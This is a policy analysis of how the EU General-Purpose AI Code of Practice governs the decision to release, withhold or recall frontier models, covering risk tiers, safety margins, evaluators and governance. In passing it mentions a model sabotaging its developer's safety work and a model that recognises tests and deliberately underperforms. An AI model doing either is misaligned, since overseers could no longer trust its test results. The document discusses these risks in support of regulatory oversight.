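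The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced a separate January 2025 workshop for model providers, alongside working-group meetings open to a wider range of participants. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced that the chairs also planned to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional workshops. By then, the drafts had already made the unacceptable tier optional for many risks and dropped the common scale.

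ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general-purpose AI* reported that several NGOs accused the Commission of yielding to large technology companies in the third draft, while the companies still found the text too restrictive. The changes to the withholding measure partly support both sides. The requirements for tiers and plans became looser, as the NGOs complained, but the rule on proceeding became stricter in the final round.

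Some reactions did not fit that divide. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, criticised parts of the third draft as a burden on smaller actors. But in its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, it welcomed Measure II.1.2 for making release decisions more transparent. That measure contained the unacceptable tiers, the conditions for stopping and the withdrawal steps, so the final text left out much of what Hugging Face had praised.

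In a letter objecting to the last round of drafting, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant changes to the final draft, when most providers had reportedly received the full text. They also believed that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes the letter in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. If the report about early access is right, providers saw the "only proceed" wording before the public did. That does not show that they influenced the wording, and a company lobbying for an easier Code is unlikely to have asked for a stricter condition.

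### Did the drafts go beyond the AI Act?

The industry's main legal objection was that the Code imposed duties that Parliament and the member states had never enacted. An early version concerned the external audits envisaged in the first draft. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act did not provide for them. In spring 2025, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, complained of provisions that were "overly complex, inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements" and argued that they would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. After publication, the Computer & Communications Industry Association's European office repeated the objection, telling IAPP that the final text was too prescriptive and exceeded the Act's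 scope.

The objection can be applied to the withholding measure because Article 55 contains no rule about release. A provider could argue that a duty to mitigate risk requires only a reasonable effort to reduce it, even if some serious risk remains.

The drafters answered that withholding a model is a form of mitigation. In the second draft, they based Commitment 13 on Article 55(1)(b), on mitigating systemic risks, and Article 55(1)(d), on cybersecurity. They described it as a way of "mitigating residual risks where safety and security mitigations are insufficient". On this view, a provider that cannot make a model safe must still deal with the risk, and not supplying the model may be the only effective way left. In the third draft, they cited Article 55(1) for the objective of helping providers assess and mitigate risks from a model's development, placing on the market or use. A provider's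 duty therefore begins before it has a product to sell, which answers the narrower objection that the Code should regulate only release.

This answer works well for the most serious cases. If a model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon and no available safeguard prevented it, a provider that released the model anyway could not easily claim to have mitigated the risk. The answer is weaker for modest risks, because Article 55 does not define how much risk must remain before mitigation has failed. The Code handles this uncertainty by letting signatories set their own criteria, which benefits companies that objected to the Code as too prescriptive.

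The objection is stronger against the surrounding procedural requirements. Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, forecasts or written conditions for stopping. The drafters could defend these under Article 56(2)(d), which covers measures and procedures for managing systemic risk and requires them to be proportionate. They cited it alongside Article 55(1) in the third draft. Several requirements they later removed were procedural, including the unacceptable tier and the detailed withdrawal steps. The legal criticism may have contributed to their removal, although the drafters publicly cited concerns about flexibility, feasibility and gaming.

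## Setting the level of risk that stops a release

The Code leaves each signatory to set its own limit on risk. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory defines criteria in its Framework, then applies them to decide whether a particular model's risks are acceptable.

### Defining the tiers

A signatory needs criteria for every systemic risk it identifies. It must always consider four risks, which the Code calls specified risks and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as a mandatory floor. It must use systemic risk tiers for these four, but may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable.

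The tiers must be measurable and must refer to the model's capabilities. Signatories may add other elements, such as the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) or estimates of harm. Each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one.

The final Code contains no sample tiers, but METR's template Framework of August 2025 does.

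| Specified risk | Example tier in METR's template |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control | The model completes, with 50% reliability, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed; a separate tier covers sabotage of the company's own safety work |
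| Harmful manipulation | Left blank for the developer to fill in |

METR offers these tiers only as illustrations, and a company whose models have already passed them would need higher ones. The weapons tier omits radiological weapons because METR expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to obtain. The Code's category includes both, so a signatory that copied the tier would have to justify leaving them out.

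Harmful manipulation is probably the hardest of the four risks to express as a tier. The Code describes it as distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, so the danger depends on a model's reach as well as its persuasive skill. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the list of four came from a dispute over whether the Code should focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to issues such as fundamental rights. Of the four, only manipulation touches on fundamental rights, and only to a limited extent.

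Capability tiers are poorly suited to that kind of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that criteria centred on capability are a poor fit for risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal, such as those to fundamental rights. A signatory can add a measure of reach to its manipulation tiers, but it cannot drop the capability element.

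### From tiers to a decision

A model can reach a tier without posing an unacceptable risk. The Framework must describe the safeguards that the signatory would need at each tier, so reaching one mainly changes what the signatory has to do before it can proceed. Under METR's cyber tier, for example, a developer must protect the model against theft before developing it. Before releasing it to outside users, the developer must also check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking capabilities and monitor for misuse.

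The signatory must also estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. The Code allows the estimate to be a number or a verbal score such as "moderate", so a signatory can comply without stating a numerical limit on harm.

The provider must then judge the overall systemic risk, but the Code does not specify how to combine the separate risks. METR lists several approaches. One sets a tolerance for a particular outcome, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another multiplies the likelihood of each harm by its impact.

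Judging the risks together can give a different result from judging each one separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the four specified risks has a 0.4% yearly chance of causing severe harm, which is within the signatory's limit of 0.5% per risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes severe harm is about 1.6% a year. The risks may also be connected, since a model that can sabotage its developer's safety work could weaken the safeguards against the other risks.

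### The safety margin

Tests can make a model look safer than it is. The safety margin is the allowance for this, and it must take account of three sources of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because its provider gives it new tools;
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance because the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do (under-elicitation);
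- the safeguards may fail because someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

The Code does not set the size of the safety margin, which must be appropriate for the risk. Better testing can justify a smaller one. Appendix 3 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and to give the model the kind of tools it is expected to have in use. If a signatory searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

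Part of the margin can be hidden in how a company scores its tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a capability test does not show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred to overstate the model's capability rather than miss it. A signatory that scores tests this way could reasonably make a smaller separate allowance for under-elicitation, but only if its Framework or Model Report explains the choice.

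### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A signatory decides that a model reaches a cyber tier when it can complete 50% of a set of expert hacking tasks. Its new model completes 38%. Outside testers have typically achieved scores about 8 percentage points higher than the signatory's own staff, so the signatory adds 8 points for weak elicitation. It also plans to give the model better tools after release and adds 6 points for the expected gains.

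38% + 8 + 6 = 52%

The signatory must therefore treat the model as having reached the tier, although the measured score is 12 points below it. Either allowance alone would have left the result below the tier, at 46% or 44%.

The result also depends on how the signatory combines the allowances. Analysts often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 10 points and a total of 48%, just under the tier. That method suits errors that could fall in either direction. Weak elicitation only lowers a score, and better tools are likely only to raise capability, so simple addition is sounder here. If the signatory had not fixed its method before seeing the score, it could have picked the one that gave the result it wanted.

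The signatory next decides whether its safeguards at this tier are good enough. Its limit is a 0.5% yearly chance of severe harm, and it estimates that the chance would be 2% without safeguards. Its filters and monitoring prevent 90% of that harm in ordinary testing, but only 60% when skilled attackers try to get around them.

| Share of harm prevented | Remaining yearly chance of severe harm | Result against the 0.5% limit |
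|---|---|---|
| 0% (no safeguards) | 2.0% | Unacceptable |
| 60% (under attack) | 0.8% | Unacceptable |
| 75% | 0.5% | At the limit |
| 90% (ordinary testing) | 0.2% | Acceptable |

The signatory should use the 60% figure because the Code requires safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure. The more a determination relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory must test it. At 60%, the risk is unacceptable, and the signatory may not proceed. It could strengthen the safeguards until they prevent at least 75% of the harm under attack. It could also reduce the initial 2%, such as by limiting access to vetted users, and then reassess the model.

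The 2% yearly chance of harm is the least certain number in the calculation. The hacking score comes from a test, but the chance of harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well their targets could defend themselves. If the signatory had estimated 1% instead, the risk with the same weak safeguards would have been 0.4%, and the model would have passed.

### Limits on capability and limits on harm

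The example uses one threshold for what the model can do and another for how much harm is tolerable. The Code requires tiers based on capability but lets signatories state the tolerable level of harm in words.

Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a substitute for measuring risk, whereas older safety-critical industries set limits on harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Some risk standards also describe a principle of reducing safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but Measure 4.1 contains no equivalent principle.

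The main weakness of a capability threshold is that it shows harm is possible but ignores circumstances such as who might attack and how. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because developers no longer tie them to a concrete scenario. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to develop scenarios for each identified risk, model how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. Signatories must take this work into account in the determination, but they decide how much weight to give it.

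According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify compliance with such a limit. This claim is only partly true of the Code, whose tiers must be measurable, although they measure capability rather than harm.

Numerical limits on harm would make signatories' decisions easier to compare, but they could create false precision. Aviation and nuclear limits apply to particular machines in known uses, while a general-purpose model has no single use and its most serious harms may have no precedent. Ziosi and colleagues point to recent work that combines capability thresholds with quantitative risk tiers and scenario-based modelling. The Code already allows this combination, which is probably the best option for cyber and biological risks, where signatories can at least describe the steps between a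 model's help and the harm.

### Models similar to those already judged safe

Many new models are smaller, cheaper or slightly altered versions of existing ones. Appendix 2 eases the assessment of such a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model may qualify on biological risk but not on cyber offence.

A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

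- it was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with a favourable determination and the AI Office has its Model Report;
- the signatory knows enough about its design, behaviour and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models. It makes the same assumption about another company's model only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. This will usually prevent a signatory from using a competitor's closed model as the reference.

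The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, though the signatory may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The signatory must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

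If the model qualifies, the signatory does not have to get independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. Nor does it have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the routine six-monthly updates to that report. METR's template includes lighter internal evaluations among these exemptions. The Code does not expressly list lighter evaluations, but it allows signatories to reuse earlier assessments that remain appropriate.

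The signatory still has to make an acceptance determination and justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. If the reference model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, the newer one probably does too, and the withholding measure would require the signatory to act immediately rather than wait out the six months.

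This approach saves effort where a full assessment would teach the signatory little, but it has two weaknesses. First, a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even though nobody has judged its risks acceptable under the Code. Second, small increases can accumulate. If six successive models each scored one point higher than the one before and the signatory dismissed each gain as minor, the sixth would score six points above the original. Appendix 2 does not expressly require a comparison with the original model, though a careful signatory would make one.

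### How the limit can fail

A signatory can set its tiers too high and still satisfy the rule that there must be at least one tier the model has not reached. In the worked example, the model would have been far below a single tier set at 90%, and no additional safeguards would have been triggered. The AI Office could object on the grounds that the Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", but the Code does not specify how far apart they should be.

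A tier can also be too vague. "Significantly increases the likelihood of success" describes the right concern about biological weapons, but two teams could disagree about whether a model does this. METR makes its tier more concrete by presuming that a model has reached it if the model performs about as well on biological benchmarks as models whose developers had already taken precautions. But METR also warns that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into a capacity for real-world harm, so a precise test may measure the wrong thing.

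Some signatories may be tempted to move a tier as a model approaches it. Revising a tier is sometimes right, for instance when better research shows that it was in the wrong place, but the timing is important evidence of why the signatory made the change. A signatory that raises its cyber tier from 50% to 60% just after a model is assessed at 52% needs a much stronger justification than one that did so before testing began. By contrast, the Code requires signatories to add a new top tier when a model reaches the old one, so the AI Office should then check whether they have kept the safeguards attached to the old tier.

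Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models when most score near the maximum. If the reference model scores 97% and its successor 98%, they look almost identical, but the successor may be far better at harder tasks that the benchmark does not include. This could hide that the successor has reached a new tier, or let a more dangerous model qualify as similarly safe. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks for the comparison, and signatories must update a Model Report if new evaluation methods or other developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms creates a similar problem, and signatories must use testing techniques that minimise it.

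The baseline can also shift. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers' growing use of marginal risk, the additional risk compared with some baseline. Companies have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. If each company compares its new model with the latest release, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk keeps rising.

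According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the Signatory Taskforce considered one version of this problem at its July 2026 meeting. It discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks, which may allow a company to advance its models when a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This leaves some room for them, but Measure 4.1 still requires a signatory to show that the overall risk is acceptable, not just that a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

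### Forecasting when a model will reach the next tier

Each Framework must contain forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, which can expose some of these problems early. A forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. In METR's template, the developer gives the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the tier.

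A forecast gives the signatory time to prepare safeguards, some of which may take longer to build than the model itself. It also helps show whether a tier is set at a sensible level. If a signatory expects rapid progress in cyber capability but does not expect to reach its next cyber tier for ten years, the AI Office could reasonably ask it to add a tier in between.

Signatories may base their estimates on surveys and aggregate forecasts, including ones they produce with other providers. The Taskforce would be a good place to produce these joint forecasts. Shared forecasts would make an unusually optimistic company easier to spot. They would be less useful if each company defined its tiers differently, because the same date would then refer to different capabilities. Agreeing on a few common tests would therefore improve comparability more than agreeing on dates.

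Signatories must also use their best efforts to gather information for these forecasts after release. At the July meeting, the AI Office explained how data on real-world use can supplement pre-release tests. Signatories could also use such data to correct an acceptance determination. For example, a signatory that assumed its safeguards would prevent 90% of misuse would have to revisit its determination if monitoring showed a much lower figure.

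### The objection that signatories set their own limits

Critics object that the companies that profit from a release also decide how much risk is acceptable. Martino Lena argues that the Code specifies where signatories must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant. Even where it requires a justification, as it does for acceptance criteria, it lets them decide how much to justify and what makes a justification adequate.

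The Code requires signatories to defend their limits to the AI Office, first in the Framework and then in the Model Report, which must include details of the safety margins used. The office can compare these documents across companies, and the Commission can challenge the limits. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

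This answer is more convincing about the quality of a signatory's reasoning than about the level of risk it accepts. In the worked example, the AI Office could easily criticise a signatory that ignored weak elicitation or relied on the 90% figure after attackers had reduced it to 60%. It would find it harder to reject the 0.5% limit itself, because the Code does not define "acceptable". The glossary describes acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. To argue for 0.1%, the office would have to rely on the severity of the harm, the precautionary principle, the state of the art and the limits set by other signatories.

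There is a reasonable case for giving companies this discretion, since they know their models best and a fixed limit could soon become outdated or fit some risks badly. Martino Lena also considers it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so quickly. Lena instead proposes a public taxonomy of the points at which companies make value judgements, controlled by the regulator. Each company would record its choices against the same list, so the AI Office could see which companies were outliers and find lenient choices more easily. The office would still need a reason to call those choices unacceptable.

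The AI Office could use its guidance to set minimum tiers or tolerable levels of harm, at least for the four specified risks. The European Commission says the office will review the Code at least every two years. Adding a common limit to the Code would be harder than setting one in guidance, because the Commission would have to invite signatories to sign the updated version, and they could refuse.

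## Taking and recording the decision before release

A signatory usually has a launch date in mind when it applies its acceptance criteria. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* shows the deadlines spread across several measures and an appendix. Between notifying the Commission and releasing the model, the signatory confirms its Framework, assesses the model, brings in outside evaluators or explains why it has none, makes the acceptance determination and writes the Model Report.

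### An example calendar

The invented dates below are for a company with its first model above the compute threshold. Business days are Monday to Friday, with no adjustment for public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 10 May | Learns that its training run will pass 10^25 operations | The two weeks for notification begin |
| Mon 24 May | Notifies the Commission and opens a public call for outside evaluators | Last day to notify |
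| Fri 18 June | Closes the call | 20 business days, the Code's example of a proper search |
| Mon 21 June | Confirms its Framework | Last day, four weeks after notification |
| Mon 28 June | Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework; testing of the finished model begins | Five business days after confirmation |
| Fri 23 July | Testing ends | 20 business days, which the Code considers appropriate for most risks |
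| Wed 28 July | Determines that the risks are acceptable and decides to proceed | Must come before release |
| Tue 10 August | Releases the model and sends the Model Report | Report due by release |
| Tue 31 August | Sends the full report, if it sent only an interim one on 10 August | 15 business days after release |

A Framework is confirmed once it has every approval required by the company's own governance rules. Confirmation is due four weeks after notification or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. Here the two-week limit would have been 27 July, well after the four-week limit. The two-week limit matters only if a company releases the model less than six weeks after notifying. A company that already sells such models will normally have a Framework and need only keep it up to date.

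The assessment in late June should build on the lighter tests run during development. METR's template suggests running these at points such as each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), the end of each post-training phase, and just before staff give the model new tools. Running these tests gives a company time to prepare safeguards before the full assessment.

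The 20 business days for testing are an example, not a fixed minimum. A company has to allow enough time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. A company that allowed five days might have a good reason, such as reusing a well-understood test, but it should be able to explain that reason.

Evaluators also need access to the version the company plans to release, because their results may not apply to it if training continues after they start. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates of GPT-5 Thinking, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Early access gives testers more time, and the launch candidates let them check that their findings still hold.

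### Independent external evaluators

Recital 114 of the AI Act mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, but the Code generally requires both. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or if the signatory searched early but could not appoint anyone qualified.

The second exception's availability depends on when the company searches for evaluators. In the example, the company opened its call on 24 May, five weeks before testing began. If it had waited until 28 June, the call would have closed on 23 July, three business days before the determination. The company could hardly have called that an early search or blamed the lack of outside testing on a shortage of evaluators.

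Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and proper information security. They must also be independent, which the glossary defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and being free from its control when reaching conclusions. A fee for the work presumably does not count as dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer might not qualify as independent.

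The AI Office is working on a scoring system for these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response to their comments in October. The experts suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The office describes the document as its current view, which may change, so a signatory cannot yet treat a good score as conclusive proof that the requirements are met.

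OpenAI's public documents leave it more discretion than the Code does. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, says OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. The unredacted version sent to the AI Office may be firmer. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) also cites the company's Red Teaming Network, through which outside experts test its models. These experts can find serious problems, but each counts as an external evaluator only if they meet the Code's test of independence.

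The terms of access affect how much the AI Office can learn from outside testing. The Future of Life Institute records that GPT-5's evaluators worked under non-disclosure agreements before release and needed OpenAI's approval to publish their pre-release findings, though METR did publish its full report. OpenAI also offered, on request and where technically feasible, not to retain evaluators' data. Under the Code, evaluators don't have to request this, because a signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluator's express permission.

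Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from external evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep a critical report out of the Model Report. A signatory can avoid this by agreeing with the evaluator at the outset that its report may go to the AI Office. A signatory that used no external evaluator must justify that in the Model Report, and one that did must explain its choice of evaluator.

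### When the determination fails

Suppose that on 28 July the company cannot determine that the cyber risk is acceptable, because outside testers got past its filters. It cancels the launch and starts a second round.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Wed 28 July | Records that it has no favourable determination and cancels the 10 August launch |
| Fri 13 August | Finishes stronger filters |
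| Mon 16 August to Fri 10 September | Identifies and analyses the risks again, with 20 business days of testing |
| Wed 15 September | Makes a new determination, this time favourable |
| Tue 21 September | Releases the model and sends the Model Report |
| Tue 12 October | Last day for the full report, if it sent an interim one at release |

The delay is six weeks. Reusing earlier work on the other risks could shorten it, and another failed round would lengthen it.

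No measure expressly requires the company to tell the AI Office on 28 July that the determination failed. If it later releases the model, its account of how it decided to proceed should mention the failed round, because leaving it out would be misleading. If it abandons the model before release, it never has to write a Model Report. The office could then learn what happened only from someone inside the company or by asking for the record of key decisions that Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep.

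The deadlines also leave a gap when a company changes its acceptance criteria instead of its safeguards. If it raises its cyber tier on Monday 9 August and launches the next day, the updated Framework might not reach the AI Office until 16 August, five business days after the change. The rule that a company must confirm its Framework two weeks before release does not expressly cover updates. Given the Code's purpose, the rule should cover changes to the acceptance criteria, because the early deadline would otherwise achieve little. The Model Report would still have to justify the decision under the new tier on launch day.

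### No official approves the release

The signatory sends the AI Office its reasons but does not wait for an answer. In the first calendar, the office receives the Framework six weeks before launch. A signatory that used every deadline in full could send it only about one week before launch. The Model Report may arrive on launch day, and the chapter gives the office no time to review it before release.

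The office can receive even less at that point. Under Measure 7.7, a signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The test results, the description of the safeguards and the external evaluators' reports can come later, so for up to three weeks the office may have the company's conclusions without most of the evidence for them.

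The extension applies to sending the report, not to making the decision. Commitment 7 still requires the signatory to create the Model Report before placing the model on the market. A company that wrote its justification after launch would breach that requirement and give the office reason to doubt that it had made a proper decision.

Before launch, the AI Office can ask questions or warn that it considers the Framework inadequate, but the Code does not require the signatory to wait for the office's approval. If the office disagrees with the decision to release, it therefore usually has to act after customers have started using the model. Its formal powers under the Act are least useful if the signatory has published the model's parameters, since no order can retrieve every copy.

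One reason to leave the decision with the company is that advance approval would need many more specialist staff, and the chapter's chairs were already urging the Commission in 2025 to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Another is that approval would let a company argue after an accident that the regulator had cleared the model. Under the Code, the company can't use that defence just because the office didn't object.

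Closer contact between regulators and developers before release could narrow the gap without a licensing system. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The AI Office has separately sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. For example, if an official saw test results in July, they could object while the company still had time to postpone an August launch.

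### Who decides inside the company

Commitment 8 requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory is presumed to meet this requirement if it follows the arrangement below, as appropriate for its models' risks.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of the risk process | A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or a suitable independent body |
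| Ownership, meaning managing the risks | Executives who run research, product or other activities that create the risk |
| Support and monitoring, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance that the process works | A head of internal audit or similar, supported by internal audit and outside reviewers as appropriate |

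The executive responsible for risk assessment must be separate from the business because a head of product has strong reasons to want a favourable result. A delay may reduce revenue, disappoint customers and let a competitor launch first. Someone who answers for those consequences may stop testing too early or accept a weak safeguard, without intending to mislead anyone. Measure 8.3 addresses this problem by calling for incentives and enough independence to encourage an unbiased assessment.

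This separation is a condition of the presumption, so a signatory may try to show that another arrangement works equally well. The simpler version for smaller companies requires an executive to support and monitor the risk process but does not expressly bar that person from also running research or product.

Commitment 8 does not specify who makes the final decision to proceed. A company could let its head of product decide after hearing from the risk officer and still qualify for the presumption. The risk officer has no veto under the Code, and the board committee oversees the process rather than each release. The rating criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) go further by including a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk.

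The provider of OpenAI's models in the EU is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the written justification, and OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. The AI Office could reasonably ask whether the Irish board sees the evidence before a launch, and whether it has the power to delay a launch that the American company has planned.

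The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It recommends implementation priorities for each of the three measures and adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. It also states that the Framework must describe how the provider allocates the four responsibilities, so that the AI Office can compare the plan with what happened.

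The report's legal analysis relies partly on *effet utile*, the principle that a provision of EU law should have practical effect. On this principle, the office could argue that a provider does not satisfy Measure 8.1 if its risk officer hears of a launch only after the leadership has approved it. Measure 8.2 supports the argument because it requires providers to give those responsible for risk appropriate access to information, as well as staff, money and computing power.

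### What the Model Report must explain

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to give its reasons for proceeding in three parts.

The signatory must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used, and not just report that the model passed its tests. In the second calendar, the company would need to explain how the stronger filters changed the cyber risk, how well they resisted attack and how much error it allowed for. Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to provide all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can check the explanation against them.

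The signatory must list the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its reasoning. Useful conditions are observable, such as outside testers getting past the filters in more than 5% of attempts (an invented figure) or the company opening a restricted service to the public. "A significant change in the risk environment" would cover almost anything, so it would not make clear when to act. If a listed condition occurs, the signatory has grounds to update the report and reassess the model.

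The company must explain how it made the decision, including whether governments or other outside actors influenced it, and whether and how external evaluators did. The Code does not expressly ask for names, dates or dissenting opinions. A good account would still include them, because the AI Office cannot otherwise tell whether the company decided before or after it had the evidence.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to emerging biological findings before and after deployment. It also finds that evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A report may therefore give a test score in detail but leave out who first saw it as a problem and what the provider's leadership did next.

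The signatory must send the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public sees much less. Where Measure 10.2 requires a published summary, it must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards, but it need not include the account of the decision. OpenAI, for example, publishes details of its assessments in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Such documents can describe how a developer tested a model without saying who approved its release or whether anyone objected.

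### Signs of a weak decision

Some problems are visible from the order of events, even to an official who cannot repeat the tests.

| In the company's records | Why it is a concern |
|---|---|
| The company fixed the launch date first and shortened testing to meet it | The date may have decided when testing stopped |
| Evaluators saw only an early checkpoint | The released version may be more capable |
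| The company changed its criteria after seeing the results | It may have chosen the limit to fit the model |
| The justification does not answer an external evaluator's adverse finding | The company may have ignored evidence against release |
| The risk officer's advice is missing | Those who wanted the launch may have judged the risk alone |
| The main records date from after release | The company may have written its reasons to defend a decision already made |

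None of these is conclusive. Companies have to plan launches, and a date fixed in June does no harm if they are willing to move it. Suppose the outside evaluators in the first calendar ask on 23 July for two more weeks because their results are inconclusive. A company that refuses and launches on 10 August should explain why the existing evidence was enough. If its only reason is that it has already announced the date, it has probably not made the determination that the withholding measure requires.

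Martino Lena points out that providers decide when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation, but that they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. A Model Report can list every completed test and omit one that the company cancelled. The AI Office could ask signatories to include the original test plan and explain any departure from it.

Officials can check the company's account against other sources. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, and that in its first information requests it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. An employee who saw the leadership overrule the risk team could report it to the office. The office could then compare the employee's account with internal messages and the Model Report, provided the company had kept its records from the time. Measure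 10.1 lets signatories wait to compile such material until the office asks for it, so the original dates are especially important.

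## Choosing between withholding, restricting, withdrawing and recalling

A signatory that lacks a favourable determination, or can expect to lose it, can withhold a model it has not yet released, withdraw or recall one it has released, and restrict supply at either stage. It chooses among these four measures "as necessary".

The Code does not define withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling. Its glossary, in the copy the Future of Life Institute publishes, gives any term defined in Article 3 of the AI Act the same meaning as in the Act, but Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system that deployers (those who use it in their work) already have to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

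The chapter covers models, not systems, so these definitions apply only by analogy. By that analogy, withdrawing a model ends new supply, and recalling it ends use by existing customers.

| Option | What it stops | Model served over the internet | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | All supply, before it starts | The provider never opens access | The provider never publishes the weights |
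| Restrict | Some users, uses or functions | The provider limits accounts, tools or volume | The provider changes the licence for later downloads |
| Withdraw | New supply | The provider accepts no new customers and removes the model from cloud catalogues | The provider deletes its files and asks other hosts to do the same |
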